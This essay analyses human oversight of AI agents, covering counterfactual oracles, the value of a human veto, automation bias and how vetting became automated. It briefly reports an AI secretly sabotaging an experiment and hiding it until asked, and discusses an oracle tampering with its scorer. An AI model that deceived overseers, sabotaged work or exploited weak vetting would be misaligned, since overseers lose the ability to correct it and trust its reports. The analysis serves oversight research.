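### The counterfactual oracle

The counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, is another way to break the link. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, have it write its answer first, after which a random event decides what happens:

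1. Usually, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
2. Occasionally, the system hides the answer from everyone, and a program scores it against the real outcome.

*Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* describes the two cases as use episodes, in which no learning takes place, and training episodes. The oracle can't tell in advance which kind it is in, so its best policy is to answer as if nobody will read the answer:

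```
reward = 0                           if people read the answer
reward = −(outcome − answer)²        if nobody reads it

best answer = expected outcome, given that nobody reads it
```

In the loan example, suppose that hiding the forecast has the same effect on borrowers as a forecast of zero. The oracle then learns to answer 10%, and retraining doesn't change that answer. The design stops the spiral, but the forecast is wrong when people use it. If the bank reads the answer and sets its interest rates accordingly, 18% of the borrowers default.

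Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, a company earned a fixed amount. If people saw it, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the network published a prediction of 6. During training, the network's error on hidden predictions fell to zero, but its error on published ones didn't. Ordinary retraining on published predictions would have led the network to predict 10.5 for the same company, which would have been accurate only because people believed it.

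Learning is also slow. If the system hides one answer in a hundred, the oracle needs 100,000 questions to learn from 1,000 outcomes, and the operator has to manage without those 1,000 answers. She can't simply ask a second oracle when an answer is hidden, because, as Armstrong and O'Rourke point out, the first one might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. Two banks that each used a counterfactual oracle would have the same problem if they hid their answers at different times, because each oracle would learn from outcomes that the other had influenced.

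Some questions also need extra work before a program can score the answers. For example, the oracle can learn from being asked whether a treatment works only if somebody tests the treatment even when the oracle's answer is hidden.

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, also lists several safety problems that the design leaves open. For example, the oracle might predict that a hostile government or another AI will take over the scoring program, and give answers that serve that future scorer. Training might also produce a system whose real aim is not accurate prediction.

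In the comments, Alex Turner objected that the scoring program is a physical machine, so a capable oracle could look for ways to tamper with it. Paul Christiano replied that training doesn't select for such tampering, so whether it happens depends on what aims the trained system ends up with. Wei Dai initially thought that a simple enough scoring program would rule out tampering, but the exchange changed his mind.

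## Which of the four functions protect against harm

One way to find out what the engineer contributes is to replace her with a crude script in one function at a time, while she keeps the other three. Some harms that she used to stop then get through. The script for choosing questions sends the chatbot the same request every night. The script for vetting approves everything. The script for acting runs each approved command at once, and the script for reporting returns the same short list of readings every time.

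At the shop, five kinds of harm could look like this:

- **Honest error:** the chatbot recommends the index command that blocks new orders.
- **Misleading answer:** the chatbot presents a command as a cleanup of temporary files to hide that it deletes the record of an agent's actions.
- **Misunderstood question:** the engineer asks for a faster account page and gets one without photos.
- **Harmful request:** an employee asks for a command that copies out the customers' card details.
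- **Slow damage:** every month's speed-up loosens the fraud check a little.

The table estimates how much more of each harm gets through, assuming the engineer does her remaining jobs attentively. It counts refusing to type an approved command as vetting.

| Harm | Questions scripted | Vetting scripted | Execution scripted | Observing scripted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Little more | Most of it | Little more, but it spreads faster | Errors that show only in the results |
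| Misleading answer | Somewhat more | Most of it | Little more | Whatever got past the vetting |
| Misunderstood question | The same misunderstanding every night | Most of it | Little more | Results that pass the tests but aren't what she wanted |
| Harmful request | More or less, depending on who can write to the script | All of it, if someone else was vetting | Little more | Little more |
| Slow damage | Little more | Little more | The same damage, sooner | Most of it |

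Vetting matters most for harm that a single command can do, because it happens before the command runs. An engineer who only watches the results will notice that orders have stopped or that the photos have gone, and can fix both, but she can't undo a leak of the card details.

Vetting does little against slow damage, because each step is acceptable when the engineer sees it. Loosening the fraud check by one percent is reasonable if it makes checkout faster, and so is loosening it by another one percent. Gaube and colleagues point out that some warning signs, such as an AI treating different groups unfairly, emerge only in aggregate. If a hiring system turns down slightly too many women, each rejection may look reasonable, but a year's totals would show the problem. Likewise, the engineer has to compare this month's fraud figures with last year's, since last month's will look much the same.

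How often she has to look depends on how quickly errors build up. Li and colleagues suggest choosing a target for the chance that all the work between two checks is correct. If each step is right with probability 0.95 and the target is one half, she should check at least every 13 steps:

```
0.95^13 ≈ 0.51
0.95^14 ≈ 0.49
```

A misleading answer is worded to get past the vetter, so the operator may first notice trouble in the results or by asking a further question. In a transcript Anthropic published, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment it objected to, let the run look successful, and admitted this only when asked directly. An operator who relies on a standing request for a faster page never asks the chatbot whether it changed anything else.

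Scripting the questions can also protect the shop. If the chatbot accepts only a fixed list of requests, the employee can't ask it for card details. But if the script forwards bug reports from customers, a thief can ask for them in a bug report. Vetting stops a harmful request only if someone other than the requester does the vetting, since an employee who approves his own request is no safer than a script that approves everything.

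### Power, knowledge and two other conditions

The table's assumption of an attentive engineer hides a good deal. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give four conditions that a person has to meet to reduce the risks of an AI system:

- **Causal power:** she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and what would reduce it.
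- **Self-control:** she can decide on a course of action and follow through.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests their due.

On their account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, but she could still use her position to do harm. Their example is a racist who oversees a university's admissions software and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Protecting against harm therefore also requires the fourth condition. All four conditions come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the job.

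Vetting and carrying out give the engineer causal power, because the command doesn't run unless she approves or types it. She learns what the last command did by observing, and she knows what the next one is for because she chose the question. None of the four functions supplies self-control or fitting intentions. She brings those herself, and the job can weaken them. Sterz and colleagues describe overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which could be so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. They also describe a personnel manager who has to prevent unfair rejections while inviting only the best candidates. An engineer whose bonus depends on page speed has a similar conflict when a command would speed up the checkout by skipping the fraud check.

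The power to veto a command protects little if the operator doesn't know enough to judge it. Suppose the engineer gets an approval prompt at three in the morning for a command on a database she has never seen. She can reject the command, but she is about as likely to reject a good one as a bad one. Relying too much on the AI can leave her in the same position with a database she knows well. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that over-reliance erodes a user's ability to meaningfully control the system.

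An operator who knows what the agent is doing but can't veto it also protects little against harm. If she reads a full log of its work every morning, she learns which orders it deleted during the night too late to stop it. Sterz and colleagues call such a person a mere observer. They also warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. Time pressure can have the same effect, since a working button is useless if she has only a fraction of a second to press it.

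A person who loses power may also lose some of her knowledge. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The finding concerns what people felt, not what they knew, but someone who can't change the outcome has less reason to study the situation.

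### What a veto is worth

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, offer a way to put a number on a veto. A robot has an action in mind and isn't sure how much a human would value it. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. Switching off is worth 0 and the action is worth U, which may be negative. The value of asking is then:

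```
gain from asking = average of (chance she allows it × U)
                   − the larger of (average U) and 0
```

The last term matters because the human could, instead of keeping a veto, let the robot act freely or not use it at all. If she allows exactly the actions that are good for her, asking her is at least as good as the better of these alternatives. But if her decision is unrelated to U, asking can't improve on the better alternative, because it only averages the two. For this reason, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to show a toddler an off switch.

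Suppose that each of an agent's actions gains the shop 1 with probability 0.95 and loses it 50 with probability 0.05. Blocking an action costs nothing, and for now the vetter never blocks a good one. With c as the catch rate:

```
value per action = 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 × (1 − c)
                 = 0.95 − 2.5 × (1 − c)
```

| Check | Catch rate | Value per action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | −1.55 |
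| The human testers in Anthropic's experiment | 13.6% | −1.21 |
| Break-even | 62% | 0 |
| The software in the same experiment | 89% | 0.675 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0.95 |

The testers' veto saves 0.34 per action compared with no veto, but the shop would still do better to leave the agent off. Below a catch rate of 62%, the veto reduces the loss from using the agent but doesn't eliminate it.

People who block harmful actions also block some good ones. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow the two kinds of mistake to have different probabilities. With b as the share of good actions that the vetter blocks:

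```
value per action = 0.95 × (1 − b) − 2.5 × (1 − c)
```

The change matters for describing real people. The original paper models an imperfect human as someone who errs mainly when little is at stake. Under its formula, she allows a harmful action less than half the time, however erratic she is. The testers allowed 86% of clearly dangerous commands, so the formula can't describe them.

The earlier version of Claude Code's automated check shows how the two mistakes trade off. Its fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones, against 0.4% and 17% for both steps. These rates come from different sets of actions, so the values are only illustrative:

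| | If 1 action in 20 is harmful | If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| No check | −1.55 | 0.949 |
| Fast filter alone | 0.704 | 0.911 |
| Both steps | 0.521 | 0.987 |

The cruder filter is more useful when harm is common, because each miss does so much damage. When harm is rare, it is worse than no check at all, since it blocks many good actions to stop a few bad ones. To judge whether a veto is worth having, people therefore need to know its catch rate, how often the agent does something harmful, and how much damage that does.

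The calculation counts the full value of a wrongly blocked action as lost, which is too pessimistic for coding agents. According to Anthropic, Claude usually needs one more attempt after a wrong block, because it finds another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops and asks a person. If a wrong block loses a tenth of the action's value instead of all of it, the fast filter is better than no check even when harm is rare.

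Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mainly asked whether a robot would leave its off switch alone. In their game, the robot wants whatever is best for the human, so it asks her only if her veto is worth something. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, and the human catches 13.6% of the harmful actions but also blocks 3% of the good ones, which is about the share of all permission requests that Claude Code's users reject. Asking her is then worth 0.926 and acting without her is worth 0.949, so even a well-meaning robot would act without asking.

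*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a related result. If the human isn't fully rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants. Both papers therefore recommend building AI systems that take account of this uncertainty. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that is too unsure of everything can't do much for anyone.

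### Dividing the work among several people

Organisations have long used two arrangements to avoid depending on one person. Separation of duties assigns different steps to different people, so that the clerk who enters an invoice can't also approve the payment. A two-person rule requires two people to agree before an action goes ahead.

Separation of duties works best against harmful requests. If the employee who wants the card details needs a colleague's approval, he has to deceive or recruit her. She has to read the request and have no share in the theft, but she doesn't have to be more skilled than he is. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a broader version, in which the person who oversees an AI doesn't benefit from approving its output. That would rule out the engineer whose bonus depends on page speed.

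Dividing the functions can also leave one person with the knowledge and another with the power to act on it. A colleague in another office who only vets commands might not know when the shop takes orders, and the engineer, who does know, would no longer have a veto. Sterz and colleagues' conditions must all be met by one person, or by people who talk to each other. Each person may also leave the work to the other. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers, they found that neither might end up taking responsibility.

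A two-person rule raises the catch rate if the two people make different mistakes. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, gives the standard calculation. If one inspector finds 70% of faults, two independent inspectors find 91%, because both miss only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. For people as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, the gain is much less impressive:

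```
two people:    1 − 0.864^2 ≈ 25%
six people:    1 − 0.864^6 ≈ 58%
seven people:  1 − 0.864^7 ≈ 64%
```

Exceeding the break-even rate of 62% would take seven independent testers. But if each tester blocks 3% of good actions, the seven together block 19%, and the value per action falls back below zero, to about −0.13.

Real pairs are rarely independent. People may put in less effort in a team than alone, which psychologists call social loafing. Cymek describes an earlier study of a simulated chemical plant in which two people sharing the checking did no more of it in total than one person working alone, within the margin of error.

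Her own two experiments had people search images for rare targets, as radiologists search mammograms. In each, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, one after the other. When the second inspector couldn't see what the first had marked, neither put in less effort. These pairs found more targets than people working alone, but they also raised more false alarms. When the marks were visible, the second inspector spent significantly less time searching, but the pairs still found more targets than individuals did. A second check is therefore worth having even if the second person searches less, and hiding the first verdict helps prevent that drop in effort.

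Hiding the verdict doesn't help if both people trust the same machine. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka had 80 students do a simplified flight task, half of them with an automated aid that announced most events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for those without it. When the aid gave wrong instructions, students followed them about four times out of six, although they knew the aid could be wrong and their other instruments were always right.

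Two such students would tend to miss the same events, because the lack of an alert from the aid would mislead both. *Check the box!* reports a flight-simulator study in which crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Participants did better if the researchers had told them about the bias and encouraged them to verify the system's output. At the shop, a second engineer adds little by reading the same chatbot summary of a command that the first engineer read. She would add more by reading the command itself or trying it on a copy of the database.

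### Indispensable, or worse than nothing

Li and colleagues argue that human judgment is indispensable, partly because they prove that no program can correctly decide, for every possible AI system, whether it will keep its goal forever. Such a program could also determine whether any computer program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible. Nobody can therefore rely on one complete inspection in advance, so checks have to continue while the system runs. People or their institutions have to set the standard for those checks, because an AI that serves human purposes needs someone to say what those purposes are.

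This is a good argument for keeping people in charge of the goal but a weak one for having them approve each command. The proof shows that there are limits to what programs can certify, but it doesn't show that a person would do better. Li and colleagues accept that software can do routine checking once somebody has validated it. Of the four functions, they mostly defend human control over the choice of questions, along with the standards for vetting answers.

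A better reason to keep a human veto is that the operator has information the machine lacks. In the off-switch game, asking the human is valuable only because she knows what the action is worth to her. The engineer had that kind of knowledge when she rejected the index command.

The opposing view is that a weak veto does more harm than good. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of human control. Mitchell and colleagues add that the problem can get worse over time, because overseeing an AI wears down the attention and skill the job requires. If developers then treat a tired person's approvals as evidence of good work, training will favour answers that are easy to approve. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk and haven't measured it.

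A veto that never blocks a good action can make things worse only if other people rely on it. Adding a person like the testers takes a shop that would have run the agent anyway from −1.55 to −1.21 per action. But a shop that runs the agent only because a person approves each step goes from 0, its result with the agent off, to −1.21.

A little reliance is enough to cancel the benefit even when the main protection is good. Suppose the software catches 89% of harmful actions, and a person independently catches 13.6% of the rest. If her presence leads the team to loosen the software so that it catches 87.3%, the two together stop no more than the software did before:

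```
missed before: 11.0%
missed after:  12.7% × 0.864 ≈ 11.0%
```

Skitka's students show that people do relax in this way, though their results don't settle the matter. Students with the aid missed far more of what it overlooked than students without it, yet they responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events overall, compared with 84 for the others. The aid was right 94% of the time, so they gained more than they lost by relying on it. Colleagues who place the same trust in a human vetter gain much less if she catches one dangerous command in seven.

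The danger comes from trusting a veto more than it deserves, and a team can avoid this by measuring how many errors the veto stops. Airports insert fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage, partly so that screeners see threats more often than real ones turn up. Mitchell and colleagues suggest similarly planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the person catches them. If the engineer stops only 7 of 50 fake commands, her colleagues have no reason to relax the software's limits because of her veto. They have good reason to keep her veto if she stops 45, provided she doesn't also reject too many acceptable real commands.

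## The order in which the functions are automated

Programmers handed over the typing of commands first, mainly because copying them out of a chat window is tedious. A shop that cared only about preventing harm would also start there, and would keep its engineer's veto until measurements showed that a replacement worked better. Stock traders and laboratory scientists face different burdens, and software has taken over their work in a different order.

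### Software, 2022 to 2026

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, programmers who used it still performed all four functions themselves. They typed the question, read the code, pasted it into their own programs and typed back any errors. A month earlier, ReAct had used a script to act on a model's answers and report the results back to it, but ReAct was a research project, and its typical command was a Wikipedia search.

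AutoGPT, an open-source program from March 2023, scripted nearly everything at once. The user typed in a few goals, and the program did the rest:

```
repeat:
    ask the model for its reasoning and the next command
    wait for the user to approve      (continuous mode skips this line)
    run the command
    add the result to the record
```

Its instructions advised against continuous mode, warning that the program might run forever or do things the user would never authorise. Hobbyists could now run Tallinn's main loop at home, twelve years after he described it. But the models of the time often went in circles on long tasks, and few people kept using AutoGPT for real work. The products that programmers did adopt took over the functions in stages:

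| Date | Product | What software took over | What the person still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | Only the answer | All four functions |
| February 2025 | Claude Code, first preview | Running commands and returning the results | Set the task and approved risky actions |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's Codex for the command line | The same, with an optional mode that asked for no approval inside a sandbox | Set the task and chose how much to approve |
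| December 2025 | Suggested tasks in Google's Jules | Proposing some of the tasks | Accepted or dismissed them |
| March 2026 | Claude Code's auto mode | Vetting individual actions | Set the task and looked at the outcome |

Acting and reporting were automated at the same time because a harness that runs a command already has its output. Nobody had to decide separately that the engineer should stop looking at results.

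Some Claude Code users stopped vetting months before a model could take over the checking, because they could switch off the approval prompts in 2025. Anthropic made the model's check the default for most subscribers in August 2026. People have kept the choice of task longest. In the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic studied, they still made about 70% of the planning decisions, compared with 20% of the execution decisions.

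### Trading and the laboratory

In high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, people stopped vetting individual trades early on. A person needs about a fifth of a second to react to a signal, while a trading program can respond in less than a thousandth. If someone had to approve each trade, a faster firm would trade at that price first. People still choose the strategy and set its limits in advance.

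On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Its staff had installed new trading software on seven of eight servers, and the eighth ran old code that kept sending orders. While trying to stop the losses, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made the problem worse. The independent researcher Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), finds the episode unsurprising because no such firm could stay profitable with many humans in its trading loop, so the people who had to step in needed time to work out what was happening.

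Sotala and Yampolskiy give the "flash crash" of May 2010 as another case in which automated systems did harm before a supervisor could react. A fixed rule in the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system helped where people were too slow. It paused trading in a key futures contract for five seconds, after which prices began to recover. Later that year, American regulators required brokers to run automatic checks on orders before they reach an exchange. These scripted checks restored vetting to trading, although Knight's were too weak to stop the orders in 2012.

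In laboratories, software has tended to take over the intellectual work before the physical work. In May 2025 the nonprofit FutureHouse presented Robin, a group of AI agents that looked for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. The agents read the literature, proposed hypotheses and experiments, and analysed the data, while people did the bench work. Robin's suggestions led to the selection of ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, as a candidate treatment.

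Robots can do some of the bench work too. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory. The model designed more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, and the robots prepared them and returned the measurements. People still had to supply and load the materials. This work suits robots unusually well because every test consists of moving small amounts of liquid between standard plates. Less orderly settings are much harder. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks.

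If software speeds up proposing and analysing while bench testing stays as slow as before, the backlog of untested hypotheses should grow. People would then have more vetting to do, since somebody has to decide which hypotheses to spend the next month testing.

### What AI companies measure in their own research

AI companies can automate more of their research than biology laboratories can, because AI research is mostly software. In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing figures on the automation of its research in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

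The word "led" comes from a scale by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes AL4 as the AI completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human only supervises. None of the work reached AL5, and more than 90% was at least collaborative. In one example from Anthropic, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair before asking an engineer whether to put the fix into use, so the engineer had a veto only over the last step.

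To get the 26%, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. The index weights tasks by the human working time they take. Because Claude was grading the contribution of its own model family, the 26% figure is less certain than the upward trend. If the method stayed the same, a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is hard to explain by generous grading alone.

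The same release covers vetting. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were running on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and that software screened every action beforehand. It blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions that month, or at least 21,000 actions. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look. According to IT之家, about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, go to a person.

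OpenAI measures success on tasks that its researchers delegate. Its November 2026 figures, as given in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), are for tasks that agents completed with nobody stepping in:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

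The mix of tasks changed over those months, so part of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate. Results also vary greatly by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that serves a model to its users.

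People at both companies still choose the direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) divides research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating, and finds that high-level planning makes up a "minimal fraction" of what its agents write. This is weak evidence that people choose the direction, because planning takes few words. A researcher can use one sentence to abandon a project that could take an agent thousands of lines to build.

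Anthropic tested how well Claude chooses the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice held up against the human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. People may therefore keep some of these decisions for reasons other than being better at them.

All these numbers come from companies that choose what to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases".

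### Four factors

Four factors explain most of this pattern: what the script costs, what waiting for a person costs, how easily somebody can check the work, and whether they can undo a mistake. For one function over a year, with n as the number of times somebody performs it:

```
gain from scripting = n × (d − m × L) − s

d = cost of waiting for the person each time
m = chance that the script lets through a harmful mistake
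    that she would have stopped
L = loss from such a mistake
s = cost of building and running the script
```

Checks such as tests make m smaller, and an undo function makes L smaller.

Suppose the engineer vets and pastes 10,000 commands a year, and a script for either job costs $1,000. Pasting a command takes 50 cents' worth of her time, and a harness pastes just as accurately, so scripting that job gains the shop $4,000. Reading a command to vet it takes a dollar's worth of her time. If a scripted vetter lets through one more disaster in every 10,000 commands than she would, and each disaster costs $20,000, the shop loses $11,000 by replacing her. If good backups cut the cost of a disaster to $2,000, the shop instead gains $7,000, which gives it a reason to drop her veto.

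This assumes that she vets better than the software. In Anthropic's experiment the software caught far more than the testers did, so m is negative and scripting is worthwhile even without backups.

The four factors fit the cases roughly as follows:

| Function | Cost of scripting | Cost of human delay | Ease of checking | Can people undo mistakes? | Scripted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | Low | Moderate | Tests catch many errors | Often | Early |
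| Vetting single trades | Low, for fixed limits | Very high | Easy for size, hard for judgment | Rarely | Early |
| Bench work | High | Moderate, since experiments are slow anyway | Slow | Used samples are gone | Late |
| Choosing a research direction | Low, but hard to do well | Low, since people do it rarely | Results take months | Partly | Last |

Trading is an exception because it was automated even though trades are hard to reverse, since delay was so expensive. Delay is now becoming a bigger problem in AI research too. The Next Web reports that once Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, human review of that code became the bottleneck.

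The formula also covers only the person who decides. If an agent leaks the customers' card details, the customers bear part of the loss, so L is smaller for the shop than for society. The shop will therefore automate the operator's veto sooner than its customers would want.

### The order that protection would recommend

Having a person type approved commands protects the shop only because typing is slow and requires a password, and caps and restricted accounts can provide both safeguards. An order of automation chosen for protection would therefore start with execution, as programmers did, but its next step would differ from theirs.

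The harness took over observing at the same time as execution, although only an observer is likely to catch slow damage. Keeping that protection would have taken little effort, since the harness could also have sent the engineer a weekly page of warning figures.

Automating vetting safely would require evidence before the change. A shop becomes safer if it replaces the engineer's approval with software that catches more dangerous commands. The users who turned off the approval prompts in 2025 had no such evidence, and neither did anyone who ran AutoGPT in continuous mode. Whether a check was replaced or dropped matters here, but a list of "automated" functions does not show it.

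Choosing goals is the last function to automate, whether the aim is protection or convenience. People choose goals rarely, so continuing to do it takes little effort. A mistake in the goal also spreads furthest, because every later question and check rests on the assumption that the goal is right.

The largest disagreement may be in biology. A technician asked to grow a dangerous virus can recognise it and refuse, while a robotic laboratory needs a program to screen for such requests. People still do the bench work because robots are expensive and clumsy, so this protection is accidental, and cheaper robots would remove it.

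### Why advisers become agents

Gwern argues that the pressure to remove people grows as AI improves. The reasoning rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing: speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the remaining parts come to dominate the total time. Suppose that the chatbot needs 60 seconds for each step of a repair and the engineer needs 20 seconds to approve it:

| Chatbot | Its time per step | Her time | Total | Speed-up from removing her |
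|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 60 s | 20 s | 80 s | 1.3 times |
| Ten times faster | 6 s | 20 s | 26 s | 4.3 times |
| A hundred times faster | 0.6 s | 20 s | 20.6 s | 34 times |

As long as she vets the answers, improving the chatbot can make the work at most four times faster than it is now. At some point the shop would gain by replacing her, even with a worse vetter.

Gwern illustrates the whole process with "advanced chess", in which people and programs play as teams. Programs took over choosing moves first and vetoing them second. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the program proposed moves and the human picked among them, which still helped win games. From about 2007, teams increasingly won by exploiting their opponents' human errors, including clicks on the wrong square. People now mostly prepare openings before the game.

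Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. Similarly, a clinical trial that reviews its results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial would need. An agent that only answers questions is a tool, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. Gwern notes that this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. This comparison also covers only how well agents and tools do the task, not what else they do along the way.

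Sotala and Yampolskiy reach a similar conclusion by considering the labour market. Once a machine does a job about as well as a person, it may cost less, work longer hours and make fewer errors. As machines take over more jobs, the remaining human jobs make up a larger share of the cost, which strengthens the incentive to automate those too. They add that the machines would become increasingly hard to replace, even if they had started out as subservient tools.

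Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing at once could slow or stop the change. He therefore argues that there is pressure to make the change, but leaves open whether people will resist it. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes took up that question in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*. He assumed for the sake of argument that developers could build a safe and capable oracle, and asked whether competition would make it pointless.

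He thought not, because any safe design will have a more powerful and less safe rival. An agent that avoids large side effects will achieve less than one that ignores them. People will therefore have to agree at some point not to build a more powerful system, and he argued that oracles are a good place to stop. Oracles could deliver much of the benefit, including advice on how to build a safe agent later. An auditor would also find it easier to check a rule that the AI may only put pixels on a screen than a rule that limits the size of its side effects. Finally, he expected an agent that asks permission to be easier to turn into a dangerous agent than an oracle, since a rogue employee might only have to delete the part that asks.

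Byrnes marked the post as low-confidence, and in 2022 he added that it has errors and doesn't reflect his current thinking. AutoGPT is evidence against his last point, because it used a short program to turn a question-answering model into an agent. Such harnesses also complicate the rule about pixels, because a model in a harness still only produces text. The auditor would have to inspect everything that reads the text, including programs that customers write themselves.

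One commenter objected that people can technically remain in the loop without making much difference, and that organisations have reasons to remove them, as in high-frequency trading. This weakens the case for the rule as a safeguard. His point that people will need an agreement at some stage still holds, because it depends on competition between designs, not on how oracles work.

How hard such an agreement would be depends partly on how much people would give up. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report from the research organisation RAND, models two extremes from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only makes human workers and researchers more productive. In Agent World, AI can replace them, and people can copy it as computing power allows:

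```
Tool World:   research effort = humans × (1 + boost)
Agent World:  research effort = humans + AI researchers × productivity of each
```

The boost lies between 0.1 and 0.9, so 100 human researchers with tools count as at most 190. Adding a thousand AI researchers who each match a person would bring the total in Agent World to 1,100, and the equation has no upper limit.

Across 1,000 simulations with different assumptions, Agent World grew by 5.8% a year on average and Tool World by 2.0%. By 2045, Agent World's economy was on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's, though a few runs with explosive growth raise that figure. At the median growth rates of 4.6% and 2.0%, it would be about 1.65 times as large. Tool World ended slightly ahead in about 2% of runs.

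These numbers are more useful as a guide to the incentive than as a forecast. Sytsma assumes that developers have solved the safety problems, and leaves out energy limits and the costs of transition. The result depends most on how many AI workers a given amount of computing power can run. He has no direct evidence for that number and tries values that differ by a factor of a thousand. Tool World's slow growth is also largely an assumption, because the number of people limits it by design.

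The model also leaves out an economy in which agents do the work and people approve only the steps they couldn't undo. At the shop, these approvals would add little delay at first, but they would take up a larger share of the repair time as chatbots got faster. If the engineer spends 20 seconds on one step in every hundred, she adds an average of 0.2 seconds per step. That lengthens the repair by about 3% with the chatbot that needs six seconds a step, and by a third with the one that needs 0.6 seconds.

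## How the remaining human role shrinks

The engineer can lose her veto gradually. She might begin by approving every command at the shop and, after several changes that each seemed small, end up acting only when an alarm rings.

### Five steps for one function

Suppose an agent issues 1,000 commands a week, and 10 of them are harmful. The engineer's vetting could shrink like this:

| Step | What she does | Commands she reads | When she reads them |
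|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every case | Allows or rejects each command | 1,000 | Before they run |
| Approve by category | Always allows some groups, such as commands that only read data, and judges the rest | 300 | Before they run |
| Referral | Lets software approve commands and decides only the exceptions | 13 | Before they run |
| Sampling | Picks 50 commands at random every Friday | 50 | After they have run |
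| Alarms | Waits for a warning | None in most weeks | After something has gone wrong |

The figure of 300 is an assumption. The 13 would come from software that stops nine of the ten harmful commands and 0.4% of the harmless ones, and refers every command it stops to her.

Referral cuts her reading by almost 99% and raises the share of harmful commands in what she reads from one in a hundred to about two in three, which gives her a better reason to stay alert. But the software fails to refer one harmful command, so she never sees it.

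When sampling replaces referral, the operator reads 50 commands instead of 13, but she can no longer stop any of them because they have already run. A manager who counted reviews might still think that oversight had improved.

The other functions can shrink similarly. An engineer who used to write every question might instead approve a standing list, then glance at a few of the questions the agent chose, and finally look only when a customer complains.

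### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies agents by what the user still does. It follows a user's request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022 through five versions of the same agent.

| Role | What the user does | What she keeps of the four functions |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans the research, finds the reports and asks for summaries when she wants them | All four, with help |
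| Collaborator | Edits the agent's plan, does some of the tasks and can take over the agent's share | Part of each |
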